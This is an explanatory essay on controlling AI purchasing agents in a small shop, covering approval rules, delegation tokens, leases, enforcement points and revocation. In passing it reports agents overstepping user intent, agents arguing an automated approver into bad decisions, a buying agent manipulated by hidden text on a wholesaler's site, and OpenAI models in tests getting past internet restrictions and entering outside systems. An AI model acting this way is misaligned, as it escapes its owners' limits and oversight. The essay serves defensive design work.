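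How reliable an agent must be to place orders without approval depends on what its mistakes cost. If leaving a good order to the agent saves the owner $20 of her time and a bad order costs her $180, she breaks even when nine orders in ten are good. If a bad order costs $380, she breaks even only when 19 in 20 are good. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) derives a similar break-even point for an agent deciding whether to consult others, and that point also rises when unreliable advice does more harm.

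Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, develops a more elaborate rule and tests it on investment decisions. A company has a recommendation from an AI and another from a method it has already validated, and it acts on a weighted average of the two:

action = α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (validated recommendation)

The weight α is the AI's share of authority. If α is 0.25, the company holds $70,000 of shares when the AI recommends $100,000 and the validated method gives $60,000.

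To choose α, the company first updates its beliefs about the state of the market. Suppose yesterday's beliefs, adjusted for how often markets change, imply an 80% chance of calm and a 20% chance of turbulence. The AI's new evidence puts 30% on calm and 70% on turbulence. Multiplying the two figures for each state gives 0.24 for calm and 0.14 for turbulence, which rescale to 63% and 37%. Dixon then calculates a risk score that rises when these beliefs are uncertain, when they have just moved sharply and when the likely states are costly.

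Dixon's rule chooses the AI's share, α, from a short list of options by weighing the expected long-run benefit against several penalties, and it has no fixed trust threshold. One penalty is α multiplied by the risk score and by a number for how cautious the company is. In a replay of historical market data, raising that number from 0.5 to 2.5 cut the AI's average share from 0.75 to 0.54.

The table gives mean annual growth over 500 simulated runs for each kind of AI.

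| Simulated AI | Validated method alone | AI alone | Dixon's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

With the fragile AI, the rule cut the average worst peak-to-trough fall from 35% to 12.5%, but with the perfect AI it reduced annual growth by almost three percentage points. Dixon also compared the rule with five simpler ones, and it scored best with three of the four kinds of AI. That score measures the kind of objective the rule was built to optimise, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. On return per unit of risk, the rule only tied for first with a simple rule based on the AI's stated confidence. In the historical replay with a highly reliable AI, the AI alone earned about four times as much return per unit of risk as the rule did.

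The method transfers only partly to a shop. An owner can average two opinions about how many candles to order, but not about whether to dismiss an employee. The method also requires a validated fallback, which a new shop doesn't have.

Even the simple count can mislead her if it includes orders that another agent corrected. Suppose the buying agent gets 85 orders in 100 right and the reviewing agent corrects 14 of the 15 bad ones. The shop ends up with 99 good orders, but the buying agent's own success rate is still 85%. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that authority should depend on this uncorrected rate, because the corrected one also reflects how diligent the reviewer was. A good record on $200 orders is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle $2,000 ones.

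*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) examines a scheme with six levels of authority. An agent moves up only after three consecutive good readings, and moves down only if its readiness score drops by more than 0.10 at once. An agent whose score slips by 0.05 every week would never lose a level, so an owner who wants to catch gradual decline also needs a minimum score.

### Formal and real authority

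An owner can keep the right to approve an order without actually making the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a 1997 economics paper by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which projects are worthwhile. The superior picks the project she prefers if she has found out. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough, because choosing blindly would be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, and tends to have more of it when the superior has too many decisions to study.

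Suppose the managing agent asks the owner to approve a $3,000 candle order and writes in its summary that candles are selling well and the price is good. The order doesn't count as the shop's own until she approves it, so she has the authority in the sense used so far. But if she reads only the summary, the managing agent has in effect made the decision.

Aghion and Tirole also give a reason for a superior to hand over formal authority: subordinates work harder at finding good projects when nobody will overrule them. This reason seems weaker for AI agents. A buying agent will probably compare the same ten wholesalers whether or not a person can reject its choice, so the owner loses less by keeping the right to reject it. Her difficulty is getting the information she needs to judge the choice.

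The agent may also be an unreliable source of that information. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) models training that rewards an agent when a principal approves its actions, and finds that such training makes the agent's reported confidence less accurate. This result is mathematical and doesn't measure how much real agents distort their reports, but it supports Dixon's decision not to let stated confidence alone raise an AI's share of authority.

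### What needs approval, and from whom

The most familiar rule for human approval is a value threshold, such as requiring the owner to approve every order above $2,000. The rule is easy to write, and software can apply it exactly. But an agent can easily get around it, even by accident, by splitting a $3,000 purchase into two orders of $1,500. The monthly limit of $10,000 caps the total, but the managing agent could still spend all of it in five $2,000 orders that the owner never sees.

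A spending threshold also misses acts that cost little but are hard to undo. The emails Mona sent to the regulators in two employees' names cost nothing. A returnable $1,800 order of cards may deserve less attention than a $300 order that the wholesaler won't take back. The Forum recommends stricter limits for irreversible actions, and Zheng and colleagues stress that reversibility depends on the setting. A programming agent's changes to stored code are usually easy to reverse, while a command to a chemical plant may not be. The owner could therefore require her approval for any order above $2,000, any non-returnable purchase above a much lower limit, and any letter to a public body.

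An organisation can require two people to approve the most serious acts. The Forum's pair of sign-offs is similar, but it covers only the release of a system, not each action the system takes afterwards. A second approver adds little if both approvers read the same summary from the same agent. The Forum also warns that one flaw in a model can affect every agent built on it, so two AI approvers may share a weakness.

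Project Vend, the vending-machine experiment in Anthropic's office, is a reason to be cautious about leaving approval to a managing agent. In its second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI chief executive in charge of the agent that ran the shop. By Anthropic's account, the chief executive approved far more requests for lenient treatment of customers than it refused. One experiment can't show how common this is, but it does show that approval by another agent doesn't guarantee scrutiny.

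The information an approver sees matters as much as who the approver is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated approver for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The approver reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the approver into a bad decision. When Anthropic left in the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the approver got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

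A person approving the candle order could have the same protection. She would see the supplier, the quantity, the total price, the return terms and how much of the month's $10,000 remains, along with sales figures taken directly from the shop's database. She could read the managing agent's argument for the order last.

The approval should also name the exact action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated approver identified the danger but treated earlier consent as covering the action. For example, a request to tidy up some code does not give permission to overwrite its shared history. Similarly, the owner's approval of a candle order shouldn't cover next month's order or a different supplier.

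### How well people review

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier figure was 93%. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

In a more informative experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated approver blocked 89% of the same commands.

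Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own code. The automated approver also looks weaker on real cases. It missed 17% of the 52 actions in Anthropic's earlier test in which the agent had really overstepped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But even if the experiment exaggerates the problem, 13.6% is so low that an owner would be unwise to treat a stream of approval requests as a strong safeguard.

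Frequent approval prompts also lead people to turn off permission checks. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

People may review badly because they get too many requests that mean too little to them, in which case fewer, better-explained requests would help them review more carefully. Anthropic's data give this some support. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. They evidently do read some requests and push back. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in it.

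The experiment also suggests that cutting the number of requests wouldn't be enough. Testers who had seen few prompts still let through more than four in five dangerous commands. Most of the improvement would have to come from better explanations, which Anthropic didn't test. The Forum recommends reserving review for consequential events, rotating approvers and giving them practice cases with known answers, but it doesn't measure the effect of any of these. Practice cases seem particularly useful, because the owner would learn from them how often she misses a bad order.

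When approvals are rare, a project can go unwatched after it starts, even if the initial decision was careful. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials in German public agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. A new project or a new kind of data triggered a thorough approval process, but the agencies generally didn't treat oversight as continuing after that. Some officials also reduced the scope of their projects before showing them to the compliance staff. Six interviews are too few to establish a general pattern.

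The example shop is small enough to avoid the worst of this. Its monthly $10,000 covers only six orders at the $1,500 limit, few enough for the owner to read properly. If the buying agents placed 100 orders of $100 instead, she would probably do better to let software check the limits and to read closely only the few orders she couldn't return.

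## Passing authority from people to agents and between agents

Once the owner has set a limit, an agent has to prove it to software and companies that did not set it. The payment tool and the wholesaler must both be able to check who is making the request, for whom, and how much that agent may spend. If the owner gives the agent her password, neither can check any of this.

### Logging in as the owner

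Suppose the buying agent uses the owner's login for a wholesaler's website. The wholesaler's log shows that she ordered 600 cards, whether she or the agent placed the order. The agent can do anything she can do on the site, including change the delivery address, and she can't shut it out without changing her own password. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that in August 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, warned against sharing credentials like this. NIST also objected to long-lived keys, which do little to identify whoever is using them and can end up readable in logs.

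The alternative is a token, a small digitally signed file that software presents instead of a password. An on-behalf-of token identifies both the person who delegated the task and the agent carrying it out. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, argues that such tokens should replace impersonation. With such a token, the wholesaler's log would show both the owner and the buying agent. If three agents had ordered cards that week, she could find out which one bought the 600.

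Tokens help less when an agent uses a web browser the way a person does. South notes that a website can hardly tell such an agent's clicks from the user's.

### Authenticated delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, had proposed a fuller scheme that January. It lets a third party check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has allowed the action. The scheme extends OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a calendar app read someone's flight bookings without their airline password, and OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who that person is. In the shop it would work like this:

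1. The owner logs in to an OpenID provider, a service such as Google that vouches for her identity. The provider issues a user ID token.
2. She registers the buying agent with the provider. The agent gets an agent-ID token, which can also describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token. It contains a reference to each of the other two tokens, such as a digital fingerprint, along with what the agent may do and when the grant expires.
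4. The agent presents the tokens to the wholesaler, which checks that they are genuine and belong together before it accepts an order.

The agent-ID token can prevent honest mistakes as well as fraud. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's credentials. The portal gives the agent a patient's video assessment, which it cannot process, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat about unused information. If a token had identified the agent's limitations, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

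South and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme has drawbacks. Users may have to sign in separately for each service, and the OpenID provider can track which services an agent visits. Some restrictions work only if the other party enforces them. A wholesaler that ignores the $1,500 limit in the token will still accept an order for $1,800, so the shop also needs its own check. The law sometimes lets a wholesaler judge an agent's authority by appearances, but a wholesaler that reads the token no longer has to.

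### What the standards cover by late 2026

South's white paper concludes that existing standards work well when one organisation controls the agents, the tools and the login service. They work less well when an agent deals with another organisation, keeps working long after its user has left, or passes tasks to other agents. The example shop could use these standards to manage its own ordering software, but they would work less well for its dealings with wholesalers.

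NIST asked for comments on agent identity in February 2026 and received about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said that more respondents favoured extending existing standards than favoured a more radical break.

In September, NIST published final guidance on protecting tokens, which covers their lifetimes and the keys used to sign them. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an example from the guidance, in which attackers forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. In the shop, someone who stole the managing agent's signing key could issue leases that looked genuine.

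NIST followed this in October with ten principles for agent identity systems. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, under these principles, each agent has its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and receives only minimal, temporary access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

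Many of the technical parts come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. South and @IT describe several that would be useful to the shop.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange | An agent can ask a central server for a narrower token for another agent | The managing agent obtains a $1,500 token for a buying agent |
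| Rich Authorization Requests | A request can specify details instead of a broad category such as "payments" | The token specifies the wholesaler and the amount |
| DPoP | A token works only with a matching secret key | A thief who copies a token from a log cannot use it |
| Transaction Tokens | Details of the original authorisation travel with a request from program to program | The payment tool can see which lease led to a payment |

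### The confused deputy

Even a correctly identified program can use its authority for the wrong purpose. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the standard case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held billing records. A user who had no permission to change the billing file told the compiler to save some output under that file's name. The compiler did have permission, so it overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a **confused deputy**, a program led to misuse authority that it holds for someone else.

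The compiler had **ambient authority**, meaning access rights that apply to everything a program does, whoever asked for it. The shop's bank credential creates the same risk if the payment tool holds it and pays any invoice that one of the shop's agents submits. For example, a fraudster sends the buying agent a fake $9,000 invoice, the agent forwards it and the tool pays. The agent's lease allows only $1,500, but the tool uses its access to the full $50,000.

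A capability token prevents this because it identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. Hardy's user would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file instead of a file name, and the user had no token for the billing file. The shop's payment tool would pay an invoice only if given a token that covered it. The buying agent's token covers $1,500 of greeting cards, so the tool would refuse the $9,000 invoice.

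The token would not stop every fraud. Suppose a dishonest wholesaler's website contains hidden text that persuades the buying agent to spend $1,400 on worthless cards. The order is for cards and within the limit, so the tool pays. The shop loses $1,400 instead of $9,000. Bucci, Caballero and Karp call this "Confused deputy 2.0" in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, because the attacker manipulates the agent's understanding without breaking any access rule. An agent with separate tokens for cards and candles could also be tricked into using the wrong one.

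The permission also has to stay attached to the request it authorises. Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system that signed permissions and requests separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to valid permissions. The designers fixed this by using one signature to cover both.

### Passing on a narrower grant

The managing agent gets its authority from the owner and passes some of it to each buying agent. Attenuation is the rule that no grant it passes on may be wider than its own. A lease for $1,500 of cards satisfies this rule because the managing agent may place orders of up to $2,000 for any stock.

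Macaroons, a token format published in 2014, enforce attenuation with a chain of signatures. The payment tool has a secret key k. H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.

s₀ = H(k, "orders up to $2,000")

s₁ = H(s₀, "greeting cards only")

s₂ = H(s₁, "orders up to $1,500")

The managing agent holds s₀. It calculates s₁ and s₂, then gives the buying agent s₂ and the list of restrictions. The buying agent can add a restriction by calculating s₃, but it can't remove the $1,500 limit, because that would require s₁, which it cannot calculate from s₂. When the buying agent presents the token, the payment tool recalculates the chain from k, confirms that the result matches and checks the order against every restriction.

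Macaroons let agents narrow a grant, which is called attenuation, without contacting a central server. Token Exchange requires the agent to contact the server each time, which is slower but gives the server a record of every grant and makes grants easier to cancel. Some newer proposals lack attenuation. For example, Bucci and colleagues report that AAuth, an internet draft designed around an agent's "mission", does not yet support it.

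An owner might avoid these complications by forbidding buying agents to delegate, as the card lease does. Bucci and colleagues warn that such bans lead to credential sharing. A buying agent that needed help comparing prices could give a helper its $1,500 token, when a token that only allowed the helper to read prices would be enough.

### Seven valid leases and one broken ceiling

Attenuation only compares one grant with another, so the managing agent could issue seven valid $1,500 leases in a month, even though they total $10,500.

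A payment tool that keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would take it above $10,000 might not keep the shop within its limit, because an order can commit the shop before any money leaves the bank. If wholesalers send their invoices 30 days later, all seven agents could place their orders before the tool had any payments to check, and the shop would owe $10,500. Even if every wholesaler required immediate payment, the seventh agent might be able to spend only $1,000 of its $1,500 lease.

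The software that issues leases should therefore reserve the full amount at the time of issue. It can issue a new lease only if:

amount spent + amount reserved for open leases + new lease ≤ $10,000

Six leases reserve $9,000, so the software must refuse a seventh for $1,500, but it could offer one for $1,000. When a lease ends, any money the agent has neither spent nor committed becomes available again.

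| Event | Spent under ended leases | Reserved for open leases | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software issues six leases | $0 | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| One lease ends after $1,100 of orders | $1,100 | $7,500 | $1,400 |
| Another ends after $1,200 of orders | $2,300 | $6,000 | $1,700 |
| The software issues a seventh lease | $2,300 | $7,500 | $200 |

The software must check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic operation. Suppose it has issued five leases and has $2,500 left when two requests for $1,500 arrive together. If it checks both requests before subtracting either amount, it will compare each one with the full $2,500 and approve both, and the total will again reach $10,500.

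Reservation leaves some money idle. If buying agents typically spent $1,100 each, seven of them would spend $7,700, yet the software would have refused the seventh lease. The 48-hour expiry limits how long unspent money stays reserved. An owner could instead let the managing agent issue more leases than the budget covers, as airlines overbook flights, but then $10,000 would no longer limit what the managing agent can promise.

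### The Provable Authority protocol

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these ideas in a protocol for approving payments by people, organisations and AI agents. All five authors are executives at ChainIT, which developed the protocol. Suppose the example shop used it for a $1,200 card order.

The shop would first need an authority record stating who may act, for what purpose, within what limits and with whose approval. Each change to the record creates a new version. The buying agent's grant goes in a separate entry that nobody can edit, although a later entry can amend or cancel it. This entry proves that somebody made the grant, but the agent can't use it to spend money. For everyday work, the agent has a short-lived credential that allows it to propose payments but not to make them.

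When the agent proposes the order, the software puts its details, including the payee, destination account and amount, into a standard format and calculates a digest, or digital fingerprint, from them. If anyone changes the amount to $1,300 or substitutes another account, the digest changes and the earlier approval no longer applies.

The software then checks the order against the authority record and the shop's policy, and confirms that nobody has cancelled the grant. It may use a saved copy of the grant's status if the copy is recent enough:

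current time − time of the saved copy ≤ the shorter of the risk limit and the policy limit

If the risk limit were ten minutes and the policy limit five, a seven-minute-old copy would exceed the policy limit, and the software would have to request the current status. High-risk payments, such as those to new payees, always need a live check. Supporting evidence, such as a sanctions check on the wholesaler, has its own age limits.

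Next, the software reserves $1,200 of the budget atomically. In the paper's example, an agent has $5,000 left for the month and two $4,000 requests arrive at once. One gets the reservation and the other fails. The protocol makes this reservation for each payment, not when somebody delegates authority, so the shop would still need its own reservation system for the seven leases.

A person must approve the exact digest of any payment outside the agent's limits. In another of the paper's examples, an agent proposes paying a new vendor $50,000, and the finance director and a second person must both approve. Their approval covers only that payment and does not raise the agent's usual $5,000 limit. After they approve, the software repeats its policy and status checks in case something changed while they were deciding.

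If everything passes, the software issues a single-use credential for that payment, which expires within seconds or minutes. The program that connects to the bank recalculates the digest from the actual payment instruction, uses up the credential and sends the payment. If the bank doesn't respond, the program must find out whether the payment went through before trying again, because otherwise the shop could pay twice.

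Blackburn and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a worked scenario about an invented company but don't report any tests, so it is unknown how much delay the checks would add, how many legitimate payments they would block or how well an implementation would resist attack. The approach is plausible because it builds on established methods. European payment rules, for instance, already require authentication codes tied to a specific amount and payee. But Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol won't stop fraud when an authorised person is deceived, or when an attacker controls a legitimate agent that can still use its own key. The $1,400 order for worthless cards could also pass every check if the dishonest wholesaler was on the shop's approved list.

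### Who answers for a sub-agent

Longer chains of delegation make it harder to tell who authorised an action. Suppose the owner changes the rules so that a buying agent may use a helper, and the helper asks another company's agent to place the order. South argues that the wholesaler should be able to verify the whole chain back to the owner, not just the identity of the last agent. Bucci and colleagues want each agent in the chain to record what authority it received and what it passed on. Without such records, evidence of what a temporary helper did may disappear when the helper does, or its actions may be logged as the buying agent's.

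An agent cannot pay compensation or meaningfully suffer a penalty, so identifying the helper isn't enough. Bucci and colleagues suggest borrowing a default from human organisations, in which those who delegate a task are responsible for what their delegate does unless they can meaningfully assign responsibility to someone else. In the shop, responsibility for the helper's order would pass up through the buying and managing agents to the owner. The other company's agent complicates this, since that company might be responsible for some mistakes but not others. The two businesses should agree on which mistakes each is responsible for before the agent places any orders.

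### How instructions change along the chain

The card lease left out the owner's wish for a varied, returnable range. Even if she states that wish, agents in a long chain can drop it as they pass her request along. The managing agent might shorten the request to "holiday cards, up to $1,500". If the buying agent then asks its helper for "the cheapest 600 holiday cards", the helper could order 600 copies of one non-returnable Christmas design.

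Bucci and colleagues call this loss of meaning "semantic decay". Attenuation did not prevent it here, because each agent passed on a grant no wider than its own. Attenuation can even hide the problem, since "holiday cards" is narrower than "cards" and looks like a sensible restriction.

South and colleagues propose that an agent receiving a task should reply with a structured account of what it believes it may do, for the user or delegating agent to approve. If the helper replied "600 cards, one design, no returns", the buying agent could object, but it might approve the order if it had received only the managing agent's shortened instruction. Storing the owner's own sentence beside the lease's fields would help here too, if the sentence reaches every agent in the chain. Neither South and colleagues nor Bucci and colleagues measure how much meaning is lost at each step, so it isn't clear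 how long a chain can safely be.

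## Checking each action and withdrawing authority

A lease limits the buying agent only if something refuses the orders that break it. In a machine-run organisation, an **enforcement point** does this. It is software outside the AI model that checks each consequential action before it takes effect. It can easily compare an order with a spending limit. It is harder to deal with orders that are harmless individually but can be harmful together, and with orders that followed the rules when the agent made them but no longer do. The enforcement point must handle these too.

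### One order, from request to record

Suppose the buying agent wants to order $1,200 of greeting cards on Tuesday morning.

1. **Request.** The agent sends a structured request to the ordering software, giving its lease number, the wholesaler, the goods and the amount. Only the ordering software can place the order.
2. **Decision.** The enforcement point compares the request with the lease and the shop's current records, then permits or refuses it.
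3. **Effect.** If the answer is yes, the ordering software sends the order. Once the wholesaler accepts it, the shop owes $1,200.
4. **Record.** The software writes the request, the decision and the outcome to a log that no agent can edit.

Zhu gives the decision an exact form. An event e, such as this order, may change the organisation's state S at time t only if four conditions all hold:

Valid(e, Sₜ) = Schema(e) ∧ LeaseActive(e, Γₜ) ∧ Authorized(e, Pₜ, Qₜ) ∧ Precondition(e, Sₜ)

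The symbol ∧ means "and", Γₜ is the set of leases active at that time, and P and Q are the Permission and Privilege that the lease grants.

- **Schema** requires the request to have the right form. "Some nice cards, about $1,200" fails, because software cannot compare it with a limit.
- **LeaseActive** requires a current lease. The same order fails at 9:05 on Wednesday, five minutes after the lease expires.
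- **Authorized** requires the lease to cover the act. An order for candles fails.
- **Precondition** requires the state of the shop to allow it. If the agent has already spent $600 of its $1,500, the $1,200 order fails even though the lease is active and covers cards. The order also fails if the reviewing agent hasn't checked it.

If all four conditions hold, a program with no AI model in it makes the change and adds the event to the log. However well the buying agent argues for its order, all four must still hold.

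The log should also include refusals, because they show the owner what her rules have missed. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a system from their company, Aurite AI, that refuses any action nobody has defined and shows it to an operator, who can then write a rule for it. In the shop, if a wholesaler required a $30 trade account, the software would refuse to open it, and the owner would see "open trade account" on a list and could decide whether to allow it. The list has one line per type of action, not one per attempt, because an agent may keep retrying a refused action and fill the list. The order would still have to wait until the owner looked at the list.

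### What revoking every lease achieves

Zhu concludes from his condition that if the owner stops issuing new leases and revokes all the active ones, agents can make no further material change to the organisation. Without an active lease, LeaseActive is false for every request, so no request is valid.

The conclusion depends on every material action going through the check, which is much harder to ensure. It also requires that nobody can forge a lease. Zhu says that a shared credential, a side channel or a tool that bypasses the check would invalidate the result. The example shop does not meet the first condition, because all its agents pay with one bank credential. A buying agent that had kept a copy could pay a wholesaler directly after the owner had revoked every lease. It could also pay through a website that had saved the shop's card details.

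Agents can also find ways around controls that nobody had known existed. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that, in cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then exploited software vulnerabilities to enter outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said that these models had fewer safeguards than its public products, so the incident is weak evidence about ordinary business agents. It does show that a capable agent can get past controls without anyone having given it a way around them.

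Even with perfect mediation, revocation stops only new acts by agents. If the buying agent signed the shop up for a monthly delivery last week, the wholesaler will keep delivering and the shop will owe money for each delivery. An owner who wants to rely on Zhu's result should therefore give the bank credential only to the payment tool, list every other way money can leave, and then run a drill by revoking all the leases and trying to spend something.

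### Allowed orders that add up to a forbidden purchase

Suppose the managing agent forgets that it has already issued a lease for greeting cards and issues another. On Tuesday the two buying agents each order $1,400 of the same cards from the same wholesaler. Each order is within its $1,500 lease and below the $2,000 limit per order, but together they make a $2,800 purchase that should have gone to the owner for approval. Bucci and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which one agent combines several grants to do more than any one of them was meant to allow, and attribute it to the lack of any check on the total.

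Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, proposed a general way to write such checks in March. They call the sequence of steps an agent has taken on a task its path, and argue that many rules only make sense as rules about paths. Reading a customer database is harmless, and so is sending an email to an outside address, but an agent that does one and then the other may be leaking data. They write a policy as a function:

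π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, P is its path so far, s* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the agents. The check returns the probability that the action would break the policy. An access list is a special case that ignores P and Σ and always returns 0 or 1. An instruction in a prompt makes bad paths less likely but doesn't block any of them, so it doesn't count as a check of this kind.

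The split purchase needs Σ, because each buying agent's own path contains only one order. The shop's policy could be:

π = 1 if (orders for these goods from this supplier in the last seven days) + (proposed order) > $2,000, and otherwise 0

The total is $1,400 for the first order, with a result of 0, and $2,800 for the second, with a result of 1. The software then has three options, which Kaptein and colleagues call pass, steer and block. Steering suits this case because the owner may have wanted both orders, so the software pauses the second and asks the owner.

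The rule would miss two orders placed eight days apart, or orders to two different wholesalers. A 30-day window would catch more splits, but it would stop the shop from reordering a card that had sold out. The rule can also fail when copies of the shared record briefly differ, which Kaptein and colleagues say can happen in a working system from Kyvvu, the company where two of them work. If both $1,400 orders arrive at the same moment, each check may read a previous total of $0. The shop can prevent this with the same atomic check it needs for the seven leases.

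An organisation with many policies also has to combine their results. Kaptein and colleagues use the probability that the action breaks at least one policy:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If five policies each return 0.2, v is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. An organisation that blocks everything above 0.5 would stop this action, although each policy gave it a low score. The formula treats the five results as independent, so if all five respond to the same fact, such as an unfamiliar supplier, it counts that fact five times. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that policies can interact in this way, and recommend running a new policy for a while in a mode that only logs what it would have done. They also concede that current scores mostly measure how serious a concern is, because nobody has enough labelled data to turn them into real probabilities. Their paper reports no experiments. For a small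 shop, a few yes-or-no rules like the one above are probably more useful than the full calculation.

### Approved in the morning, forbidden by the afternoon

At 10:00 on Monday, the enforcement point approves a $1,400 order and queues it, because the wholesaler takes orders only in the afternoon. At noon the owner cuts the shop's limit to $1,000 an order. At 2:00 the queue sends the order because it is still marked as approved. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, calls this kind of failure "Workflow Authorization Drift", according to Shajari.

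Shajari's solution is to give an agent's effective authority a version number, which he calls an **authority epoch**. The number goes up by one whenever that authority changes in any way. Each approval records the number that was current when the software gave it. Just before the action takes effect, an enforcement point compares that number with the current one and refuses the action if they differ.

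In the shop, the software approves the $1,400 order under epoch 1. The owner then cuts the buying agent's limit to $1,000, which moves the agent to epoch 2, so the enforcement point refuses the order at 2:00. If the shop's policy allows a second attempt, the order goes through the full check again and fails because it exceeds the new limit. A queued order for $900 would also be refused at first but would pass on the second attempt.

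Repeating the spending check at 2:00 would have caught this order too, but the epoch has the advantage that it can advance even when nobody has edited a limit. If the owner's tests of the agent no longer apply to current conditions and her policy therefore reduces the agent's authority, the epoch advances and every older approval lapses. An approval from epoch 1 still fails if the authority later recovers, because it recovers under epoch 3.

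A change of epoch can also cancel too much. In Shajari's system one number covers everything an agent may do, so a change to its authority over candles would cancel its pending orders for cards. In other cases the epoch doesn't change when it should. Suppose the reviewing agent approves the card order, then withdraws its approval because the wholesaler has stopped accepting returns. The buying agent's general authority hasn't changed, so its epoch stays the same. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases but hasn't built it.

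The amount of protection the comparison gives depends on where it takes place. Shajari describes several arrangements, four of which appear here with their equivalents in the shop.

| Where the software compares the numbers | In the shop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent makes the request | At 10:00, before the order joins the queue | Any change while the order waits |
| Immediately before the outside call | At 2:00, as the order leaves the queue | A change in the instant before the wholesaler accepts |
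| At the outside provider | The wholesaler's own system refuses outdated orders | The protection is only as good as the wholesaler's system |
| In one step with the change itself | The shop's database checks the number as it updates the budget | Anything outside that database |

Most wholesalers will not check a customer's epoch numbers, so the second row is the best the shop can expect for its orders. Bucci and colleagues consider some race between a request and its revocation unavoidable. But the gap in the second row may last only a fraction of a second, compared with four hours in the first.

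Shajari tested epochs in a trading program built on an open-source project, with a simulated broker. In one test, the program approved an order under epoch 1. Conditions then changed so that the supporting evidence no longer applied, which reduced the agent's authority and moved it to epoch 2. When the agent presented the old approval, the program refused it and did not call the broker. When a change did not affect the agent's authority, the epoch stayed the same and the order went through.

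Another test moved the simulated market from familiar to unfamiliar conditions. The agent's order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost the right to trade live. It regained its authority when familiar conditions returned. Given the same evidence, a cautious policy set the limit at $1,000 and banned live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed $5,000 and live trades. The policies should differ in this way, because evidence about an agent doesn't determine how much risk its owner wants to take.

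These are a developer's tests of his own prototype, and they show that the mechanism does what he designed it to do. The stale order went straight to the enforcement point, so no test involved an order waiting in a queue. No real broker took part either, so the race in the second row of the table remains untested. The system also can't react to a change it hasn't detected. If the owner announces the new $1,000 limit in a chat message and nobody enters it in the software, the epoch stays at 1 and the $1,400 order goes out.

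### Expiry, revocation and work in progress

The simplest way to withdraw authority is to let it expire, as the card lease does after 48 hours. This works even when the owner can't act, such as when she is in hospital. Bucci and colleagues argue that systems should check whether the person behind a grant can still change or cancel it. Current standards do not cover this check. A short lease is a crude substitute for it, but it limits how long agents can continue without her.

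Expiry comes too late when the reason for a grant disappears early. Suppose the owner buys $1,000 of cards herself at a trade fair on Monday afternoon. The buying agent's lease remains valid until Wednesday, and if the agent buys more, every check will pass. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution". Zhu's leases also close when the task is complete, the budget runs out or the agent stops sending a regular signal that it is running, but somebody still has to tell the software that the cards have arrived.

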